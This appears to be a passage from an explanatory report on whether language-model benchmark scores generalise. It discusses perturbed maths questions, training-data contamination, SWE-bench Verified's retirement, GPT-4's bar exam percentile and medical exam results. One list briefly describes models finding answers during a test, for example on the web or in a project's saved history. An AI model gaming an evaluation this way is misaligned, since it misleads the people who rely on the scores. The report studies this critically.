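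Finding no significant drop does not rule out a small one. A model that gets 88 of the 100 original questions right has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test could easily miss a drop of 3 or 4 points. Comparing a model's results on each altered question and its original could detect smaller drops, but Ivanova and colleagues did not have results for individual questions. When they analysed groups of seven unrelated models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

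Ivanova and colleagues also doubt that the new questions were equally hard. In one template, the original problem is about 62 toys, but the altered versions have between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 87% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82% of the time with the larger numbers. That difference, 4.5 points before rounding, is close to the 5.9-point fall in the model's accuracy across all templates. For a Llama model, the difference was under 1 point. Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that they kept the numbers within a range the models could handle. If larger numbers caused some of the drop, that part would reflect weak arithmetic rather than trouble working out which sums to do, but it would still matter to users whose problems involve larger numbers.

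### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger effects when they added a clause that should not change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". When asked how many kiwis Oliver has, both o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

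With clauses like this, one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many of these errors are reasonable. People rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a model may take the remark about small kiwis as a hint not to count them. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions, so the new experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant clause to each of 945 problems. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by about as much as in the original paper.

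GPT-5.5 then checked whether the added clauses were truly irrelevant. It accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" but rejected a remark that referees had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers. It kept only 117 of the 945 problems. On these, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

The rejected basketball clause does change the answer on a natural reading, so the filtering was necessary. But 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The choice of judge is a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 may have called clauses ambiguous for the same reasons that lead language models to misuse them, in which case the filter removed the problems that models fail. When Claude Opus was the judge, it kept 36% of the problems rather than 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from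 zero. This makes the result more credible, but no people judged the clauses.

One of the original results also counts against the idea that models merely misread the questioner's intention. Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have made the intention clear, but they did not help the two small models whose results are described. For GPT-4o and the newer models, a reasonable misunderstanding remains a plausible explanation of much of the drop.

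### Newer models and the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 solves nearly all grade-school problems, so any effect of changing the questions is hard to detect. McCoy and colleagues had the same problem with o1. On their standard tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. When it formed acronyms, for example, its accuracy was 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second.

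The researchers therefore made some of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", so it could no longer rely on the first letter. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its performance also differed between rot-13 and the less common rot-12, which shifts letters by 12 places, but only when the decoded sentences were not very likely. Even where accuracy was the same, o1 sometimes needed more reasoning, writing far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones.

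Steady scores on an easy benchmark are good evidence that a model can handle changes to easy questions, but little evidence about harder ones. Dai and Fan could detect the effect of a different separator on counting because they lengthened the string until each model failed. A robustness test for a strong model likewise needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Deciding which questions are equivalent

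Every experiment of this kind depends on a judgement that two questions are the same in the respect that matters. Hardly anyone would dispute this for changes of layout, but rewording is less clear-cut. Mizrahi and colleagues' checkers rejected about 10% of GPT-3.5's paraphrases for the simple language tasks and 16% for the harder ones, although keeping the faulty ones would have barely changed the rankings. In one accepted pair, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81% to 42% when "term" replaced "word" in "Create a word that excludes the letter". A term can consist of several words, so the two requests are not quite the same.

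The tester also has to decide which wordings the result should represent. An average over 200 paraphrases by GPT-3.5 measures how a model responds to the kind of instruction GPT-3.5 writes, but people who use a model at work may write shorter, vaguer or misspelt ones. Mizrahi and colleagues found similar instability with the handwritten instructions, which suggests that it was not peculiar to machine-written text, but researchers wrote those instructions, so they may also differ from what users write.

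Changes to a question's content require the most judgement. Addition in base 9 uses the same procedure as ordinary addition but may be harder, and a remark about small kiwis may be irrelevant or a hint. A tester who makes only trivial changes can be fairly sure that any drop in accuracy is a weakness of the model, but learns little about how it handles new inputs. Larger changes test more of the inputs a capability claim covers, but leave more possible explanations for a drop. Testing people on both versions would rule out some of these explanations by showing whether the altered questions are harder for someone who has the skill. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues did this.

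## New questions the model cannot have seen

Rewording a question can make it harder, so a lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores.

Contamination matters because it breaks the link between the tested items and the item population. A margin of error treats the tested items as a sample of others that nobody tried, but an answer recalled from memory says nothing about items the model hasn't seen. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of a benchmark's items and can solve 60% of new ones. Its score will be

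0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%

With 1,000 items, the usual margin of error is 2.6 points, so the interval lies far above the model's accuracy on new items. More items from the same contaminated source would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

Removing the memorised items may not solve the problem, because the rest are not a random sample. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which come from specialists and are copied by fewer websites. The remaining items would then be harder, on average, than the full benchmark.

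### OpenAI's checks for GPT-4

OpenAI searched GPT-4's main training data for the test questions. It removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as seen if any of them appeared in the data. It then rescored GPT-4 without the seen questions and, for the exams, reported the lower of the two scores.

Most scores hardly changed when questions that were in GPT-4's training data were removed. On HumanEval, 25% of the problems were in the training data, and removing them lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.6%. These figures imply that it solved about 71% of the removed problems, but there were only 41 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

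On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4 did worse on the multiple-choice questions it had seen before. It got 25 of those 39 questions right (64%), compared with 51 of the 61 others (84%). Excluding the seen questions raised its overall score from 163 to 169. The seen questions may have been harder, or GPT-4 may have seen them without their answers, since OpenAI's search for seen questions ignored the answers. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* argues that no human has taken an LSAT with 39% of the questions missing, so nobody knows whether 169 is a good score on such a test.

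OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by accident and left that benchmark out of its results. It had included some of GSM-8K's practice questions on purpose, but its search of the training data matched only about 1% of the test questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on items that had never been public and 95.6% on public items that OpenAI had kept out of training. This is good evidence that the score holds for new items of that kind.

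A search for identical strings misses items that differ slightly from the originals. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a problem with new names and numbers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items. The model's scores rose to GPT-4's level, and the usual text-matching filters did not catch the rephrased items. OpenAI also did not search the data from GPT-4's later training on human ratings, which it thought unlikely to contain many test questions.

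### Programming problems before and after September 2021

Most of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021. Codeforces has published new programming problems for years, so testers could compare GPT-4's scores on problems from before and after that date. Horace He, whose results AI Snake Oil reported, found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% and 0% to 28%, so twenty problems are enough to show a difference but not to measure it precisely.

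Newer problems might be harder, so Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a sign of memorisation that does not depend on difficulty alone. They counted mentions of each of 8,116 Codeforces problems on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among problems from before the training cutoff, GPT-4's programs did better on those with more mentions, even after allowing for difficulty. Among later problems, the number of mentions made no difference. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty ratings missed, the pattern should have continued after the cutoff.

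The association was weak, however. The odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions. These mentions are a rough measure of what GPT-4 had seen, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some other factor may have affected both exposure and performance.

The timing of the drop is stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty would not produce such a sudden change. When prompted with only a problem's title, GPT-4 also gave a link to the contest where the problem appeared, although the model had no internet access.

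The Codeforces rating of 392 in GPT-4's exam results came from recent contests, so memorisation did not inflate it. But a recently posted question isn't necessarily new. Bubeck's group at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on 100 LeetCode problems posted after October 2022. LeetCode collects questions that companies ask in job interviews, and some may have circulated online earlier.

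### A new set of grade-school problems

The evidence on grade-school mathematics is more favourable to GPT-4. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new benchmark, GSM1k, to resemble GSM-8K as closely as possible. The company Scale AI paid people to write the problems without help from any language model. A typical problem is to find the price at which Lee must sell 6 shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24.

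The researchers matched the two benchmarks in several stages:

1. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with the same number.
2. Another person solved each problem without seeing the answer. The researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After this and a final quality check, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained.
3. The researchers removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM-8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. This left 1,205 problems.

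People shown four GSM8K problems and one from the new set, GSM1k, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM-8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
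| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 75.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop of the models tested. Most of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models also did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. The change in GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 1 point. GPT-4's score on short word problems of this kind therefore generalises to new items, which is the second step of generalisation.

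Even the models with large drops had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2's GSM-8K score overstated its ability but was still some evidence of it. The model scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

The strongest models might have done well because their developers removed test items from the training data, or because the models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the originals. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and they think it unlikely that the company took special care to remove test items for that model alone.

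The study also found that contamination was probably not the only cause of the lower scores on the new questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM-8K tended to lose more points, but only modestly so. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM-8K problems in training but lost almost no points, while Math-Shepherd lost 7 points even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Developers can tailor a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores highest.

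Some of the checks on difficulty were weak. The timed test, with 14 people, could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The researchers also tested two models older than GSM-8K, which could not have seen it, but GPT-2 solved only about 1% of the problems in each set, too few to show whether one set was harder. The size of the drops also depended on the prompt. With different worked examples, Phi-2's drop shrank from 6.3 to 3.4 points and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 6.2 to 2.3.

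GSM1k also tests only whether a model can solve new problems of the same kind, because its writers imitated GSM8K. GPT-4o solved 93% of the GSM1k problems, but 63% of similar problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues had added irrelevant details.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was one reason OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, one of the main benchmarks of the following years. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks based on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and its fix has to pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had checked the tasks. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models,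 now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

One reason was that the tests rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But a model that failed just those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

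The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 reproduced it from the project's release notes in its chain of thought. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

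The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires something that the description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that relies only on programming skill. OpenAI's evidence shows that contamination occurred and could help models, but not how many points each model gained from it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Even the audit's lower count of broken tasks left only 72.6% of the tasks sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, for example, so using new tasks is not enough if the scoring rule is wrong.

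### Whole test sets in the training data

By late 2026, some models could write out large parts of a benchmark from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model went on to write out another complete test question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt, they counted that item as leaked.

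ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM-8K in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

The adjusted scores are lower limits rather than estimates of ability, because they give no credit for leaked items, some of which a model might have solved anyway. On GSM-8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the items that had not leaked and 92% of those that had. It might not solve 86% of new problems, since it may have seen items that it did not reproduce. A fresh set of problems like GSM1k would be a better test.

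### Private and regularly replaced items

Some benchmarks are designed to use questions that models did not see in training. LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent contests and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). The creator of Financial Touchstone, which tests how well models understand company reports, kept its questions and answers private until publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used it to test 20 models and checked for remaining contamination by comparing models with different training cutoffs.

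Secrecy solves only part of the problem. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways in which information can inflate a score or change what it measures:

- The item itself is in the training data, perhaps in a rephrased or translated form.
- The source of the item is in the training data, such as the published case reports behind a private test of medical genetics.
- The item asks for a prediction, but the model's training data includes the outcome.
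- The item is new but follows a familiar pattern, so the model can answer without the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web or in a project's saved history.

Keeping items private prevents only the first. The last has become more important as models use tools, and benchmark developers cannot rule it out in advance because it depends on what the model can access in a particular run. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the test from the network and reading the record of the model's actions.

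Private questions also lose their secrecy with use, because a researcher testing a commercial model has to send them to its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back a few GSM1k problems as a check against leaks. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so developers may have trained later models on it.

Replacing a benchmark's questions may change how difficult the test is. If one model scores 70% on January's questions and a newer one scores 75% on June's, the newer model may be better or June's questions may be easier. Testing both models on June's questions would distinguish between these explanations, provided that neither model had already seen the questions.

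## Exams designed for people: the bar exam and medical licensing

Even if a model has never seen an exam's questions, its mark may not mean what the same mark would mean for a person. OpenAI's main example of GPT-4's human-level performance was the bar exam. When a person passes it, clients and employers expect them to have many skills that the exam didn't test. Expecting those skills of a model means taking the fourth and fifth steps of generalisation, to other tasks and to real use.

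### Why an exam works for people

An exam tests a small part of what a profession requires, but it can support a broad claim about a person because, among human candidates, the tested skills usually go together with many untested ones. Normally, someone who can answer 200 questions on American law has been to law school, can follow a client's account and remember it a week later, and knows not to invent court cases.

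Suppose that 90% of candidates who pass the bar exam can draft a sound contract, compared with 40% of those who fail (the figures are invented). An employer who knows only that a candidate passed then has good evidence of a skill the exam didn't test. But both percentages describe people. Exam results might not predict a model's drafting ability, and only tests on models can show how often the two go together.

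Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. Even among people, a test made for one group may not suit another. The SAT was built for older teenagers, so a school would not use it to assess young children.

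### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can check whether a test works the same way in two groups, a property called measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of the ability being measured have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics question in difficult English lacks it, because people still learning English will miss the question more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. Without measurement invariance, equal scores need not mean equal ability.

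In the simplest version, the answer to an item depends on the trait it is meant to measure, plus noise:

answer = α + λ × trait + noise

A loading measures how strongly a trait is linked to the answers to a test item. Sühr and colleagues compared published loadings for a personality test, based on 470 people, with loadings they estimated from 100 runs of GPT-4. One item, which is meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the test taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its loading was 0.60 for people, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so it explained about 6%.

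This is a weak test of whether exam scores carry over. It concerns personality, and the 100 runs all came from one model, so their answers differed only by chance. There is no obvious reason for that variation to follow the traits that distinguish 470 different people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

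In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) examined whether a test measures the same abilities in chatbots as in people. They took a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had completed and gave it 20 times to each of six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each item, they compared students and chatbots that had done about equally well on the rest of the test. If the test worked the same way for both, those students and chatbots should have had about the same chance of getting the item right.

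| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Item 20 | 55% | 100% |
| Item 17 | 48% | 98% |
| Item 6 | 92% | 48% |
| Item 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

The averages are close, but different questions were hard for the two groups. The more cautious of the researchers' two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 items as working differently for chatbots, four in their favour and six against. More questions like item 20 would have put the chatbots far ahead, and more like item 6 would have put them behind. The test included figures and formulas, so the chatbots may have misread some images rather than misunderstood the chemistry. That would explain some of the gaps but not make the total scores comparable.

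Models and people seem to agree more closely on which questions are difficult in some subjects than in others. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 open models on school and language exams. On the easiest set of English reading questions, they found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 between a model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who chose it. The correlations were generally weaker for history and economics. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found a closer match in college algebra, with correlations above 0.8 between item characteristics estimated from GPT-3.5's answers and those estimated from students' answers. An algebra score may therefore be easier to compare with human scores than a history score, though agreement on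 difficulty does not establish that models and people also match on skills the exam doesn't test.

### GPT-4's bar exam score and the "top 10%"

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has a multiple-choice half of 200 questions and a written half of essays and practical writing tasks. Each half is worth 200 points, and the most common pass mark is 270 out of 400. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext, gave GPT-4 a simulated exam. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the written part, a total of 298.

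OpenAI said this score was around the top 10% of test takers but gave no source for the figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, traced its likely origin to a footnote in a draft by Katz's team, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent exam. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish them for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

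Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois, the median score, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with the scores of several groups besides the February test-takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
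| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of the article gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the comparison with those who passed. The figures for first-time candidates make it possible to check which is right:

1. The average first-time candidate scores 287.6, so GPT-4 was 10.4 points above average.
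2. If scores follow a bell curve, a place at the 62nd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34 points.
3. About 30% of first-time candidates then score below 270 and fail, which leaves 70% who pass.
4. Of all first-time candidates, 62% score below GPT-4. Taking away the 30% who fail leaves 32%, and 32/70 is 46%.

The figure in the table fits this calculation better than the one in the abstract. The 15th percentile for the written part is probably a few points too low, because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that part, including people who made up for it on the multiple-choice half and passed.

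Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used candidates from before the pandemic, who had probably learned more. Neither point resolves the objection to comparing GPT-4 with February candidates. Discarding high essay scores affects GPT-4's score, not the comparison group, and the July chart also predates the pandemic, since Illinois stopped publishing such charts in 2019.

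July candidates are a fair comparison group for claims about people who take the exam, but claims about lawyers should use only candidates who passed. February candidates are a poor choice for either. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 remains after the correction, since Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

### Grading the essays

All these percentiles assume GPT-4 earned its 140 points on the written part. Official graders receive training, follow detailed guidelines for each question and first grade 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz's team reported no such guidelines. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but the scores those answers received are unknown. The graders were lawyers on the team who reported no training in grading bar exams, and their grading was not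 blind at first.

Independent lawyers then graded samples without knowing where they came from, and their marks matched or exceeded the team's. This makes bias in GPT-4's favour somewhat less likely, but these lawyers apparently had no official guidelines either. Martínez also finds the essay result surprising because GPT-4's percentile was no higher than GPT-3.5's on two AP English exams and the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

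A grading error could change GPT-4's percentile a good deal with little effect on whether it passed. If its true score on the written part were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that part, but its total would be 289, still well above a passing score of 270.

### Repeating the multiple-choice half

The multiple-choice score has held up much better. Martínez ran the same questions 50 times, with two prompts and five temperature settings, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, compared with the 75.7% Katz's team had obtained. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

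Martínez's 95% interval, 74.7% to 76.4%, is a reasonable range for another run of the same exam. For new questions of the same kind, the margin of error could be as large as 6 points either side, because the exam has only 200 questions.

A bigger change of prompt did affect the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions, model answers and detailed instructions. These scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates. Human candidates also prepare with sample questions, so the higher figure is not obviously unfair, but a single percentile doesn't show how much the result depends on the tester's choice of prompt.

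### From the bar exam to legal work

Even if GPT-4 deserved 298 points and the 68th percentile, the bar exam would be a doubtful guide to how well it could do a lawyer's job. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) write in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". They argue that the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. This bias favours language models, which are best at knowledge.

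Critics made similar complaints about the exam long before GPT-4. However, a human candidate's knowledge is a sign of years of study, during which most people also pick up some of the practical skills. Martínez adds that people take the exam without books, whereas a model has absorbed so much text in training that the exam is effectively open-book for it. A high percentile also means less here than on a university entrance test, because candidates only need to pass and have little reason to aim far above the pass mark.

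Bar examiners take for granted that candidates can cite real cases. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had made up. They use the incident to illustrate the danger of trusting a model because of its exam results. It shows that a language model can fail at something too basic to test in human candidates, though it doesn't show that any exam score influenced the lawyers.

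### GPT-4 on medical licensing questions

The US Medical Licensing Examination has three steps, which doctors take at different stages of their training. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on two sets of official practice questions, one of 2,173 and one of 376. They gave GPT-4 five solved examples and had it reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. A human candidate needs to answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass.

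| | Self-assessment questions | Sample exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all questions | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, all questions | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4, text-only questions | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4, questions with a missing image | 69.8% | 79.6% |

GPT-4's lead over the pass mark is far too large for chance or a few bad questions to explain. Other researchers obtained similar results. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, which combines many studies, estimates GPT-4's accuracy on the US exam at about 83%.

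The bottom row reveals the most about the exam itself. About one question in seven referred to a photograph, graph or chart, which this version of GPT-4 could not see. In one, a man has had heartburn after late meals for ten years, and a photograph shows the lower end of his oesophagus. GPT-4 picked the right cause and explained that the patient's history pointed to acid reflux whatever the photograph showed. A good student might sensibly reason the same way. But a correct answer to such a question is no evidence that the test taker can interpret the image, even though the examiner may have included the image to test that skill.

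Nori and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the first part of a question and comparing its continuation with the original wording. They found no sign that it had memorised the official questions. This does not rule out memorisation, since a model may retain the substance of a question without its wording.

### Removing the right answer

Another way to look for shallow methods is to change the answer options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results and kept the 68 questions for which this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions and wrote out their reasoning each time. The article's text mixes up the drops for three of the models,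 but the counts in its table are consistent and give these results:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions because the medical reasoning is the same. Medical questions often ask for the most likely cause or the best next step, so a test taker can pick the strongest option without deciding whether it is good enough. Once the best option is removed, the test taker must also decide that the second-best is not good enough. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study did not test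 any.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered ones DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got 40. The extra difficulty of the altered questions doesn't easily explain this gap, since both models faced it. Their identical scores on the original questions had hidden a large difference in how well they could handle a small change. The two models designed to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. With only 68 questions, the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and the interval for GPT-4o's drop runs from 28 to 51 points.

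### Newer models on professional exams

Newer models score close to the maximum on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The differences between them were not significant.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It compared 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and the best got 94.8% of the 839 questions right. All 12 were correct on 81% of the questions with complete data, so most of the exam could no longer distinguish between them.

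The researchers also compared the share of human candidates who got each question right with the share of model combinations that did, and found a correlation of only 0.40. Scores near the maximum lower such a correlation because they leave little variation to compare, so the researchers simulated test takers who found the same questions hard as people did but were uniformly better at all of them. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66), clearly higher than the real one. A model that scored 94.8% was therefore stronger than a typical candidate but also had different weak points, including questions with images, even when it received the image. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they note that their study is not a formal test of measurement invariance.

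There are fewer published bar exam results for newer leading models. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on the multiple-choice questions that Katz's team had used. After extra training on practice questions, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got slightly more than half of them right, compared with 67.5% for people. A leading model today would presumably beat GPT-4's 76%, but a higher score would not make the exam more like legal work.

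Medicine offers more direct evidence about tasks that licensing questions leave out. According to Technology Networks, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on clinical cases, one stage at a time. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The models did consistently worse at earlier stages, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. A licensing question usually supplies the relevant findings and a short list of options, so it resembles the final diagnosis stage, where the models did best.

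## Correlations across benchmarks: is there a general ability behind the scores?

An exam can support broad claims about people because those who are strong in one skill tend to be strong in others. If the same is true of language models, a model's benchmark score is evidence about its performance on other tasks, as the fourth step of generalisation requires.

Benchmark scores largely do support claims about a model's general capabilities, and the strongest argument for this is that different benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). If scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation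 of 0.68 means that the higher-scoring of two models on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study intelligence tests. It looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many tests. Suppose that five models take four tests, with these invented scores:

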